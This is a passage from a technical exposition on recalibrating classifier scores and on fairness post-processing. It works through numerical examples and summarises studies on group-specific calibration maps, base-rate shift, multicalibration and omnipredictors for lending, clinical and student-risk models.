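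Histogram binning sorts people into bins, often ten, and gives everyone in a bin the bin's outcome rate:

f(s) = positive outcomes in the bin / people in the bin.

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as a flexible form of histogram binning in which the data determine the bins.

In the first section's example, the model gives inflated scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 to people whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With unlimited calibration data, the four methods return the following scores, which show what each method can correct.

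| Raw score | True probability | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Ten equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Temperature scaling fails because dividing the log-odds cannot move a score across 0.5. Its best fit uses a divisor of about 31, which pushes every score close to 0.5. Platt scaling can shift the scores down, but its curve does not pass through all three points. The ten bins fail because all three scores are in the top bin. Bins with equal numbers of people would avoid this.

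Platt scaling needs little data because it fits only two parameters. When it is fitted to 200 people like the applicants in the example, the fitted probability near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If the base rate is 2 per cent, it needs at least 1,800 people to reach the same precision in log-odds. Histogram binning needs 100 people in a bin with an outcome rate of one half to get a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so ten such bins need 1,000 people.

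Isotonic regression needs about eight times as much data to halve its error, compared with four times for Platt scaling. It is also unreliable at the ends of the score range. If the five people with the highest scores all repay, it gives them a probability of exactly 1, yet five people who each have only an 80 per cent chance of repaying will all repay about a third of the time. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, but overfits more easily.

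### Ranking, ties and lotteries

Platt and temperature scaling keep everyone in the same order, provided the fitted slope is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two people but often gives them the same score. Histogram binning ties everyone in a bin and can also reverse neighbouring bins by chance. If the true rates in two bins are 50 and 55 per cent and each bin has 100 people, the bins will be reversed about one time in four. The hybrid that *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* calls scaling binning fits a curve first and then bins the result, so it also creates ties.

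How ties are broken matters when a fairness method approves only some of the people who share a score. Suppose a bin combines B's 200 applicants at 0.8 with the 200 at 0.5, so all 400 score 0.65, and the method approves half of them. A lottery reaches 130 good borrowers on average, as the scores predict. Breaking ties by the original score reaches 160. Under demographic parity this is a pure gain, because the constraint depends only on the number of loans. But a plug-in method for equal opportunity would compute a true positive rate of 34 per cent from the binned scores, when the real one is 42 per cent.

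When each group gets its own isotonic map, these ties do not make a label-based method perform worse on the data used to fit the maps. Isotonic regression merges people only where the group's ROC curve dips below its convex hull, and the method of Hardt and colleagues already replaces those dips by randomizing decisions.

### Which method works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of recalibration methods, tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset and ranked the methods by the change in Brier score. Recalibrating scores cannot add information about who will have the positive outcome, so any improvement in Brier score must come from better calibration, and any information lost in recalibration makes the Brier score worse.

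For yes-or-no outcomes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term, and beta calibration fits

f(s) = σ(a × log s − b × log(1 − s) + c).

Binning methods reduced expected calibration error but often worsened the Brier score. Platt scaling did worse when applied to the probability itself, as in scikit-learn, than when applied to its log-odds. When applied to the probability s, it cannot leave perfectly calibrated scores unchanged, because no α and β make σ(αs + β) equal to s for every s.

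The benefit of recalibration depended heavily on the model. On images, the best method beat more than 80 per cent of its competitors on average, while the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20 per cent. On classical models for tabular data, the best method beat about 60 per cent and the uncorrected scores about 50 per cent, so no method consistently improved on the uncorrected scores.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, reached a similar conclusion with 21 types of classifier on tabular data. Beta calibration improved cross-entropy in 67 per cent of cases and Platt scaling did so in 50 per cent. Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but slightly worsened cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Some of the strongest models seldom benefited from any method. Part of the harm may come from training the recalibrated models on less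 data.

In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, isotonic regression was the best recalibration method for four of five models over 15 random seeds. Temperature scaling failed on tree models trained with class weights, which the audit attributes to scores clustered at both ends of the range. Another likely reason is that temperature scaling has no intercept. Weighting positive cases w times as much adds log w to every score's log-odds, and Platt scaling can subtract this shift because it has an intercept.

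### Many classes

With K possible outcomes, temperature scaling still fits one number. It replaces the probability p_k of outcome k with

p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

This keeps the outcomes in the same order for each person, so it cannot correct the earlier model that swapped late payment and default. Vector scaling gives each outcome its own slope and intercept. Matrix scaling can undo a swap because each new log-probability depends on all the old ones. However, it has K(K + 1) parameters for K outcomes, which means 30 for five income bands, 812 for 28 occupations and about a million for 1,000 image categories.

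Another approach, used in the LinearPost experiments, is to recalibrate the score for each outcome against all the others and then rescale the results to sum to one. The rescaling can undo the calibration. For example, if the recalibrated scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, rescaling changes them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Berta and colleagues found that this approach is competitive when there are three outcomes but falls behind other methods as the number of outcomes grows. The best method overall was matrix scaling with a penalty on its parameters that adapts to the number of people and outcomes. Ordinary matrix scaling overfitted and did barely better than scaling with a single temperature.

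### One map for everyone or one per group

A shared recalibration map cannot correct the scores of two groups when those scores are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the model scores everyone in A 0.15 too high and everyone in B 0.15 too low. The table shows the best possible shared map, which replaces each score with the repayment rate of everyone with that score across both groups.

| Applicants | True probability | Raw score | Shared map | Group maps |
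|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top level | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, middle | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A, bottom | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B, top level | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| B, middle | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B, bottom | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A raw score of 0.65 means a 50 per cent chance of repayment in group A and an 80 per cent chance in group B. The shared map gives both groups the same number, so their errors at that score add up to at least 0.3. The map makes the scores perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole, but it only reduces the average calibration error within each group from 0.15 to 0.07. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 would approve the 400 best applicants in A and nobody in B, even though 200 people in B are just as likely to repay.

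Group maps fix this if each group has enough data. Suppose the lender estimates B's three repayment rates from n members of B. The average error from chance is then about 0.57/√n, which falls below the shared map's error of 0.07 once n exceeds about 66. With ten equally full bins instead of three levels, that threshold is closer to 200. If the shared map's error were only 0.02, the lender would need about 800 members of B even with three levels.

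A compromise is to fit one slope for everyone and a separate intercept for each group. With 66 members of B, chance errors in the intercept shift the probabilities by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.07 for three separate rates. The compromise works only if the groups' distortions differ mainly by a shift in log-odds.

### When group maps are not allowed

A group map uses a protected characteristic as directly as a group threshold does. In the example, applying a common threshold of 0.7 after the group maps gives the same decisions as applying thresholds of 0.85 for A and 0.55 for B to the raw scores. A lender that may not use group thresholds therefore cannot avoid the restriction by using group membership in the recalibration step instead.

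The rules on using demographic data vary by country and sector. US creditors that hold data on race or sex for compliance monitoring could use it to check calibration. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of one college in Ontario, notes that Canadian human rights frameworks permit using demographic data to promote equity. For medicine, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) calls for explicit legal, ethical and clinical governance of group-specific thresholds.

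*FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2022) uses no group labels. It deals with face verification, which is deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. At a threshold with a 5 per cent false positive rate overall, one standard network falsely matched Black people 15 times as often as white people. Applying the same increasing function to every score cannot change this, because a threshold with the same overall false positive rate selects the same pairs.

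FairCal has three steps:

1. Sort the photographs into 100 clusters by the network's own features, without using ethnicity.
2. For each cluster, fit a beta calibration map on the pairs with at least one photograph in it.
3. Score a new pair with its cluster's map. If the photographs fall in different clusters, average the two maps' results, weighted by the number of pairs behind each map.

Salvador and colleagues compared FairCal with a shared map and with an "Oracle" version that fits one map per demographic group. The table shows the average calibration error across groups, measured as the largest gap between cumulative predicted and observed matches. It also shows the largest deviation in a group's false positive rate when the overall rate is 1 per cent. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

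| Test set and network | Error, shared | Error, FairCal | Error, Oracle | Deviation, shared | Deviation, FairCal | Deviation, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 6.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| RFW, FaceNet (Webface) | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| BFW, FaceNet (Webface) | 6.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| BFW, ArcFace | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

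Using group labels gave the lowest calibration error in every row, but FairCal came close on the RFW photographs. FairCal helped ArcFace, the most accurate network, only a little. It also ranked pairs better than the shared map, because the clusters use information that the similarity score leaves out. *FairCal* (2021), another version of the paper, reports that the area under the ROC curve on a third set of photographs rose from 0.927 to 0.947 for one network and from 0.892 to 0.920 for another.

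The method does not guarantee calibration within an ethnic group. It works to the extent that the clusters separate people for whom the same score corresponds to different probabilities, and someone still needs group labels to check whether it has worked. Salvador and colleagues expect that a substantially different set of photographs would require new calibration data.

### The order of work

A careful developer divides the data into four parts and uses each for one step:

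1. Train the model.
2. Fit the recalibration map, using outcomes.
3. Fit the fairness step to the recalibrated scores.
4. Test calibration, selection rates and error rates in each group.

The recalibration data, like the data used to set label-based thresholds, must be separate from the training data, because a network that has memorized its training cases looks calibrated on them.

Recalibration and fairness fitting need separate data for a similar reason. A histogram map fitted to each group exactly matches the data used to fit it, so rates computed from the recalibrated scores equal the observed rates for those people. The map's chance errors show up only when it is applied to new people.

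Splitting the data into four parts can leave very few members of a small group in each. If a group makes up 2 per cent of 10,000 records, a 15 per cent share of the data contains about 30 of its members. One remedy is to train five models, each on four-fifths of the training data, and use each to score the remaining fifth. Each training record then has a score from a model that was not trained on it, and the developer can fit the map to all of these scores, as Benger and Ligett did in their census test.

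Recalibration comes before the fairness step because that step usually breaks calibration, and restoring it afterwards would remove the fairness correction. FairScoreTransformer, for example, changes a correct score of 0.5 to 0.42 in group A and 0.58 in group B to equalize the group averages. Half of the people at each of these new scores repay, so a calibration map fitted to each group afterwards would change both scores back to 0.5. Methods designed to preserve calibration, such as the one by Pleiss and colleagues, are exceptions.

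When a developer updates a system, recalibration still comes before the fairness step. A new recalibration map changes what every threshold means, so the developer has to refit the fairness step too. Recalibration is optional for label-based thresholds, because an increasing map within each group leaves the ROC curves unchanged.

### KAISEN: clinical risk models

Roy and colleagues tested recalibration followed by a threshold search on synthetic patients. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and repeated this with three random seeds, for 48 runs. The protected attribute was insurance type, which had four categories. The gradient-boosted tree model did not use it as an input, but other features acted as proxies for it.

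They used 70 per cent of the data for training, 15 per cent for calibration and 15 per cent for testing. They first used the calibration data to fit Platt scaling separately for each insurance group, with weights to balance the groups' features. They then used the same data to find group thresholds that minimized the equalized-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) while keeping at least 96 per cent of the original accuracy.

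| | Equalized-odds gap | Expected calibration error | Runs with a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.064 | – |
| Group Platt scaling | 0.518 | 0.058 | 19 of 48 |
| Group Platt scaling and threshold search | 0.224 | 0.058 | 48 of 48 |

Platt scaling improved calibration in 33 runs but had no clear effect on the equalized-odds gap, which changed by an average of +0.009 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.007 to +0.024). This fits the first section's example, where even the true probabilities give unequal error rates at a common threshold. The threshold search then reduced the gap by more than half.

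The study did not run the search on raw scores, so it cannot show whether recalibration helped the search. In theory, recalibration should have made little difference, because the search counted errors from known outcomes and so depended only on the ranking of scores within each group.

The small improvement in calibration is also hard to interpret. With an average of about 450 test patients per insurance group, even a perfectly calibrated score could have an expected calibration error of around 0.04. Because the patients are synthetic, the size of the fairness gain is weak evidence about real hospitals.

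### Fairness Theatre: student early warning systems

McConvey and colleagues used real records of 168,550 first-semester students at a college in Ontario. Colleges often buy early warning systems from vendors and cannot change the model, so recalibration and post-processing are among their few options. The researchers could not use the vendor's model, so they built a replica with gradient-boosted trees and treated it as closed.

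They trained separate models for domestic and international students on half of the data. They used a quarter to fit an isotonic map for each group and to configure six fairness methods, and tested on the last quarter, 42,138 students. The positive outcome is completing the programme, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the system does not flag for help.

The table compares domestic and international students. The first two rows show the effect of recalibration alone, and each later row applies one fairness method to the recalibrated scores.

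| Scores and method | Predicted to succeed, domestic | Predicted to succeed, international | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 70.4% | 85.6% | 6.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Recalibrated scores | 75.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 points | 12.5 points |
| One lower threshold for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 3.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Relabelling near the threshold | 71.3% | 92.1% | 10.0 points | 19.8 points |
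| Bias scores (Chen and colleagues) | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Selection rates forced towards 50% | 47.0% | 43.6% | 12.9 points | 7.7 points |

McConvey and colleagues write that recalibration narrowed the gaps on all three of their fairness measures, and that the gap in false positive rates between these groups widened slightly. In their figures, this gap more than tripled, and the gap in selection rates grew from 15.2 to 16.0 points. Recalibration did narrow the gap in true positive rates between men and women, from 5.5 to 3.5 points.

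The training method probably explains the wider gap. The researchers added synthetic examples of the rarer outcome, failure, which lowers the predicted chances of success. The reported rates imply that about 66 per cent of domestic and 84 per cent of international students succeed, so adding these examples would distort the international scores more. Recalibration reverses the distortion and moves more international students above a threshold of 0.5, including many who will fail.

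The fairness step had larger and less predictable effects. Relabelling widened the gaps because the implementation treated international students, the smaller group, as disadvantaged when the model already favoured them. Forcing equal selection rates would flag about half of all students, far more than advisers could help. For gender, the bias-score method nearly closed the gap in true positive rates but raised the false positive rate from 56 to 84 per cent for women and from 41 to 73 per cent for men.

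The study also shows that data from a small group can support only limited conclusions. Only 42 students in the test set had an unknown or non-binary gender. Fitting a separate logistic regression to each group's scores left their results unchanged. Three other methods raised this group's true positive rate from 66.7 to 72.2 per cent, a difference of one student out of 18.

### When base rates change

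A calibrated score can become wrong when outcomes become more or less common. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, correct for this separately in each group. If the group's base rate changes from b to b′, the new score s′ satisfies

L(s′) = L(s) + L(b′) − L(b).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A person's odds of a positive outcome equal the group's base-rate odds times a factor that measures how strongly the person's features point to that outcome. If that factor stays the same, only the base-rate odds need updating. When the base rate rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.82, a factor of 1.91. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 1.91, so the new score is 1.91/2.91, or 0.66. A score of 0.20 becomes 0.32.

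The correction assumes that, within each group, people with the positive outcome have the same mix of features as before, and so do people with the negative outcome. This assumption fails if, for example, group B's repayment rate rises because more strong applicants apply, while people with the same features repay as often as before. The old scores are then still correct, and the correction would make them wrong. The base rate can change in the same way whether or not the assumption holds, so it isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

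When the assumption holds, an existing rule keeps its true and false positive rates after base rates change. It therefore still satisfies equalized odds if it did before, but it generally no longer satisfies demographic parity or predictive parity. The earlier rule, for example, approves 40 per cent of each group. If B's base rate rises from 38 to 50 per cent, the rule still approves 68.4 per cent of the B applicants who would repay and 22.6 per cent of those who would default, but it now approves 45.5 per cent of B overall. The repayment rate among B's approved applicants rises from 65 to 75 per cent.

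The lender can estimate the new base rate before it knows any new outcomes. One method corrects the scores using the current estimate, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the example, the first average is 41 per cent, and later rounds approach 50. This requires calibrated scores, so Asiaee and Aryan recommend recalibrating on the old data first. Another method solves

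selection rate = b′ × true positive rate + (1 − b′) × false positive rate

for b′, using the old error rates and the new selection rate. It needs no calibrated scores, only the same assumption about features.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the correction on synthetic data in which two groups' base rates changed from 30 and 50 per cent to 50 and 30 per cent. The old rule had a selection gap of 10.6 points. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores reduced the gap to 2.3 points, and correcting the scores first reduced it to 2.0. The correction adds little here because demographic parity depends only on the share of each group selected. It matters more for estimating accuracy and choosing the common selection rate.

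All of the tests used data constructed to satisfy the assumption, so they do not show how often it holds in practice. The correction also requires knowing each person's group at decision time, so it faces the same legal limits as any other group-specific map.

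## Calibration across many overlapping subpopulations

A separate recalibration map for each group works if everyone belongs to exactly one group. But a woman in group A belongs to two groups, and the map for women may give her a different score from the map for group A. The lender could instead fit a map for each combination of attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and many would contain too few people to fit a map reliably.

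Calibration within each group also does not guarantee calibration within combinations of groups. In the example population, 400 applicants have a score of 0.5. Suppose half of them in each group are women, and repayment at this score depends on both group and sex:

| Score of 0.5 | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 of 100 repay | 30 of 100 repay | 100 of 200 repay |
| Group B | 30 of 100 repay | 70 of 100 repay | 100 of 200 repay |
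| Both | 100 of 200 repay | 100 of 200 repay | 200 of 400 repay |

The score is calibrated for A, for B, for women and for men. But it is 0.2 too low for women in A and men in B, and 0.2 too high for men in A and women in B. An auditor who checked group and sex separately would miss these errors.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to rule out such errors. A score is multicalibrated for a collection C of subpopulations if

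Calibration across a collection C of overlapping subpopulations requires that P(Y = 1 | S = s, X in U) = s for every subpopulation U in C and every score s that occurs in U.

Their working definition allows an error of up to α and ignores a share α of each subpopulation, because some scores are too rare to check. The subpopulations can overlap and need not involve protected attributes. The collection C might contain every group that can be described using four features. It cannot contain every possible subset of people, because that would include each person as a subset of one. The score would then have to equal everyone's true probability, which nobody can learn from a limited sample.

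### Correcting one subpopulation at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can start from an existing score or from 0.5 for everyone. It then repeats three steps:

1. Go through every subpopulation and every score level, skipping combinations with too few people.
2. If the outcome rate differs from the average score by more than the permitted error, shift the scores of everyone in that combination by the difference.
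3. Start checking again, and stop when no combination needs a correction.

Suppose C contains A, B, women, men and the four combinations. The algorithm first finds a gap among women in A with a score of 0.5. Of these 100 women, 70 repay, so the algorithm raises their score to 0.7.

This correction creates new errors. The only women who still have a score of 0.5 are the 100 in group B, and just 30 of them repay, so the score is no longer calibrated for women. The algorithm has to keep going:

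| Correction | People it applies to | Repay | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in A at 0.5 | 100 women in A | 70 | 0.7 |
| Women at 0.5 | 100 women in B | 30 | 0.3 |
| Members of A at 0.5 | 100 men in A | 30 | 0.3 |
| Members of B at 0.5 | 100 men in B | 70 | 0.7 |

Although corrections can undo one another's work, the process always ends, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Suppose n people have an average gap of δ between true probability and score. Shifting all their scores by δ reduces the sum of squared distances by

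Σ(p* − s)² − Σ(p* − s − δ)² = 2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ².

In the example, each correction removes 100 × 0.2² = 4. The total starts at 400 × 0.2² = 16 and reaches zero after four corrections. In general, the total cannot fall below zero, and each correction removes at least a fixed amount. If the algorithm starts from 0.5 for everyone, knows the outcome rates exactly and corrects only gaps of at least 0.05 among at least 1 per cent of the population, it makes at most 10,000 corrections.

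The same argument shows that multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy. The Brier score falls with every correction, here from 0.178 to 0.170.

To score new applicants, the lender has to store the corrections and apply them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains. If the lender swapped the first two corrections in the table, a woman in A would go from 0.5 to 0.3 under the rule for women. The rule for women in A at 0.5 would then not apply to her, and she would keep a score of 0.3 even though her chance of repaying is 70 per cent.

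Real data adds a further difficulty. The algorithm chooses what to correct by looking at the data, so if it keeps using the same records it may correct gaps that arose by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by adding noise to the measured rates, a technique from differential privacy. The number of records with outcomes that they need then grows in proportion to

log(number of subpopulations) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

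where γ is the smallest subpopulation's share of the population. Extra subpopulations are cheap if they are large enough. Going from four to the 77,520 that four out of 20 yes-or-no features can define increases the requirement by a factor of about eight at most. Precision is expensive: halving α multiplies the requirement by 45.

Searching a very large collection of subpopulations also takes time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can be much faster than solving a learning problem that computer scientists consider hard.

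Multicalibration does not equalize error rates, and its inventors do not think it always should. In their example, a company predicts Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalize errors would be wrong, but so would basing them on ancestry alone. Multicalibration makes the company look for further information within each population. When equal error rates are the goal, the inventors suggest applying a correction such as Hardt and colleagues' to a multicalibrated score.

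### When post-processing does no better than chance

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth et al., 2017) gives the strongest theoretical case against post-processing. In its example, a lender knows each applicant's group and one other signal, such as a good or bad credit record. Both predict repayment well, but group predicts it slightly better.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In the high-repayment group 950 people repay, and in the low-repayment group 50 do. In both groups, the credit record matches the outcome for 90 per cent of those who repay and 90 per cent of those who default.

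The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the credit record. It approves everyone in the high-repayment group and nobody else, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A post-processor sees only this decision and the applicant's group, and each determines the other. It can therefore achieve equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which makes half of its decisions wrong. But a lender who approved everyone with a good record would satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 10 per cent.

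The problem arises partly because a yes-or-no decision discards information. With the true probabilities as scores, a post-processor could find the 10 per cent rule. But Woodworth and colleagues show that scores can also fail if the model is too simple. If the model can use only one feature, group membership is again the best choice, and everyone in one group scores 0.95 while everyone in the other scores 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, yet post-processing them does no better than chance.

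Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers have to consider fairness during training. They propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then post-processing the resulting classifier on the other half. However, they prove that finding the best fair classifier is computationally hard in general.

### What multicalibration adds

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, give a condition under which post-processing works. The developer chooses a class of models for comparison, such as all small decision trees. If the score is multicalibrated for the groups, the models in this class and certain combinations of them, post-processing yields a rule about as accurate as the best fair model in the class.

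In the example from Woodworth and colleagues, suppose the rival approves people with a good credit record. The scores of 0.95 and 0.05 are not multicalibrated for it, because they are wrong for the people it approves:

| Group | Credit record | People | Repay | Score from group alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High repayment | Good | 860 | 855 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| High repayment | Bad | 140 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
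| Low repayment | Good | 140 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Low repayment | Bad | 860 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

To be multicalibrated, the score must use the credit record. With thresholds of 0.8 for the high-repayment group and 0.2 for the low-repayment group, the lender then approves exactly the people with good records, which gives equalized odds and an error rate of 10 per cent.

The general argument has the same logic. A post-processor picks the rule that looks best according to the scores. If the scores give the right error rate and fairness gaps for the best fair rival, that rival is one of the options, and the chosen rule looks at least as good. If the scores are also right about the chosen rule, it really is at least as good, apart from small errors. For equal false positive rates, the scores must be right on average in four places:

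| Where the scores must be right | What the post-processor computes from them |
|---|---|
| Within each group | The number of people in the group who default |
| Among the people each rival approves | The rival's error rate |
| Among the people each rival approves in each group | The rival's false positive rate in that group |
| Among the people that any rule with group-based thresholds approves | The error rates of the new rule itself |

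The last condition follows from calibration within each group if the groups do not overlap, but is a separate requirement if they do. In the first example in this section, a rule might approve women in A at a score of 0.5 and reject everyone else at that score. The scores predict that 50 of these 100 women will repay, but 70 do, even though that score is calibrated for women overall and for group A overall.

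### One parameter per group

Globus-Harris and colleagues also show that the best rule for overlapping groups needs only one parameter per group. Let g(x) be 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else, and let β_g be the share of all defaulters who belong to group g. The rule for equal false positive rates, when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, first adds up the parameters λ_g:

Λ(x) = Σ λ_g × (g(x) − β_g).

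A wrong approval now costs 1 + Λ times as much as a wrong rejection, so by the cost formula in the first section the rule approves a person if

S(x) > (1 + Λ(x)) / (2 + Λ(x)),

as long as 2 + Λ(x) is positive.

In the example population, 45 per cent of defaulters are in group A and half are women. If the parameter is 1 for group A and 0.5 for women, the thresholds are 0.64 for women in A, 0.57 for men in A, 0.45 for women in B and 0.23 for men in B. These two parameters set all four thresholds, and with ten overlapping groups, ten parameters would set all 1,024.

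The algorithm starts with all the parameters at zero. In each round, it uses the scores to compute each group's false positive rate, then raises the group's parameter if the rate is too high or lowers it if the rate is too low. For each decision, the final rule picks one of the rounds at random and applies its thresholds. The method needs no outcome data, so it is a plug-in method like those in earlier sections, but its assumption is weaker than requiring the scores to be true probabilities.

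The guarantee is loose, however. If the multicalibration error is at most α, the error rate can exceed that of the best fair rival by up to

4√α + 5α.

With α = 0.01 this is 45 percentage points, and reducing it to about 4 requires α = 0.0001. A calibration error of 0.0001 would be hard to verify, because with ten bins even a perfectly calibrated score would show that much error by chance in a test on 100 million people.

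The fairness limit is also weak for small groups, because it applies to the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of the population who both belong to the group and default. If that share is 2 per cent, a limit of 0.01 allows a gap of 50 percentage points.

Globus-Harris and colleagues ran a small experiment on Pennsylvania census data, with overlapping groups defined by race and sex. After 2,000 rounds, the largest weighted gap was 0.0098, just within the limit of 0.01, and the error rate was 19.9 per cent. Tighter limits reduced accuracy only slightly. The scores came from ordinary gradient-boosted trees without multicalibration, so the experiment is evidence that the algorithm works but does not test the theorem.

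### Many goals from one score

Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) independently proved closely related results in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*. They want a single score that works for many goals, including goals not yet chosen. For example, a hospital might later have to ration a treatment, divide it equally between two groups or give more weight to missed diagnoses. Their method treats the score as the true probability, simulates outcomes from it and finds the best rule for the simulated population.

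The goal determines how accurate the score has to be. For yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, two conditions are enough:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Within each group, the average score is right among the people each rival approves.

The average for each rival can include people with different scores, so this condition is easier to meet than calibration at every score level. For more complicated losses, Hu and colleagues require either full multicalibration within each group or a correct average among all the people a rival treats the same way.

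They also prove that calibration within each group is necessary, using an example with four equally common types of applicant, all scored 0.5. In each of two groups, half the people have a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The rest never repay in one group and always repay in the other.

The rival approves three-quarters of the 50 per cent applicants in the first group, a quarter of those in the second, and nobody else. The score is right on average for the people the rival approves. But a post-processor that must keep the rival's selection rate in each group can only choose at random within the group, since everyone has the same score. The post-processor's error rate is 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the rival. The score is 0.25 too high in the first group and 0.25 too low in the second, and these errors cancel in any check that combines the groups.

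Hu and colleagues cover many more losses and constraints than Globus-Harris and colleagues, but assume that the groups do not overlap. Meeting that assumption could mean splitting ten overlapping groups into 1,024 separate ones, each of which needs its own data. Globus-Harris and colleagues handle overlap directly, but only for error rates and a few fairness criteria.

### How often models need multicalibration

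Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the largest test of whether multicalibration algorithms help in practice. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as seniors or Black women. They compared ordinary training alone, ordinary training followed by a standard recalibration method, and ordinary training followed by a multicalibration algorithm. The multicalibration algorithms were the original by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family by Haghtalab and colleagues. The study included more than 40,000 runs on tabular data and 1,700 on text and images.

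The main measure was the largest smoothed expected calibration error in any group. The table shows the results on MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure, with the best settings for each multicalibration algorithm.

| Model | Training only | Isotonic regression | Haghtalab and colleagues | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
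| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.104 |

Multicalibration brought no significant improvement to the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall, but it did help the other three. Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern on most of the tabular data. The main exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where multicalibration reduced the largest group error of the better models by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network lost about 2 points of accuracy as a result.

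The last column is the same for all six models, and all six have an accuracy of 83.5 per cent. One setting gave all the training data to the multicalibration algorithm and none to the model. That setting probably performed best each time. If so, the algorithm built the same new model six times instead of repairing six different ones.

Multicalibration was more useful for text and images. The original algorithm reduced the largest group error in five of six experiments:

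- from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer that detects cancer in tissue images;
- from 0.094 to 0.047 for a network that classifies product reviews, though accuracy fell from 86.7 to 84.8 per cent;
- from 0.060 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a small language model that detects toxic comments.

Isotonic regression did even better on the toxic comments, at 0.032, and improved on ordinary training in four of the six experiments. It needs no tuning, while the multicalibration algorithms are very sensitive to their settings. Trying all the settings for one tabular model took one to two hours with 100,000 records. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying standard recalibration first. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms having to round scores to a few levels at every step.

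These results do not show that ordinary scores meet the conditions of Globus-Harris and colleagues. The study checked calibration in 10 to 20 groups, but not among the people that rival models would approve. The scores of 0.95 and 0.05 in the credit record example would perfectly pass a calibration check of the two groups. The study also did not include large language models used as risk scorers, which have much larger calibration errors.

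### Why large networks may already be multicalibrated

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, offer a theoretical reason why ordinary training can be enough. They consider every subpopulation and score range that a network with k nodes can pick out. Let c(X, S) be the output of such a network, between −1 and 1. They prove that if a network with n nodes has a loss within ε of the lowest possible for its size, then

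|E[c(X, S) × (Y − S)]| ≤ √(α + ε) for every such c,

for all but (k + 2)/α values of n.

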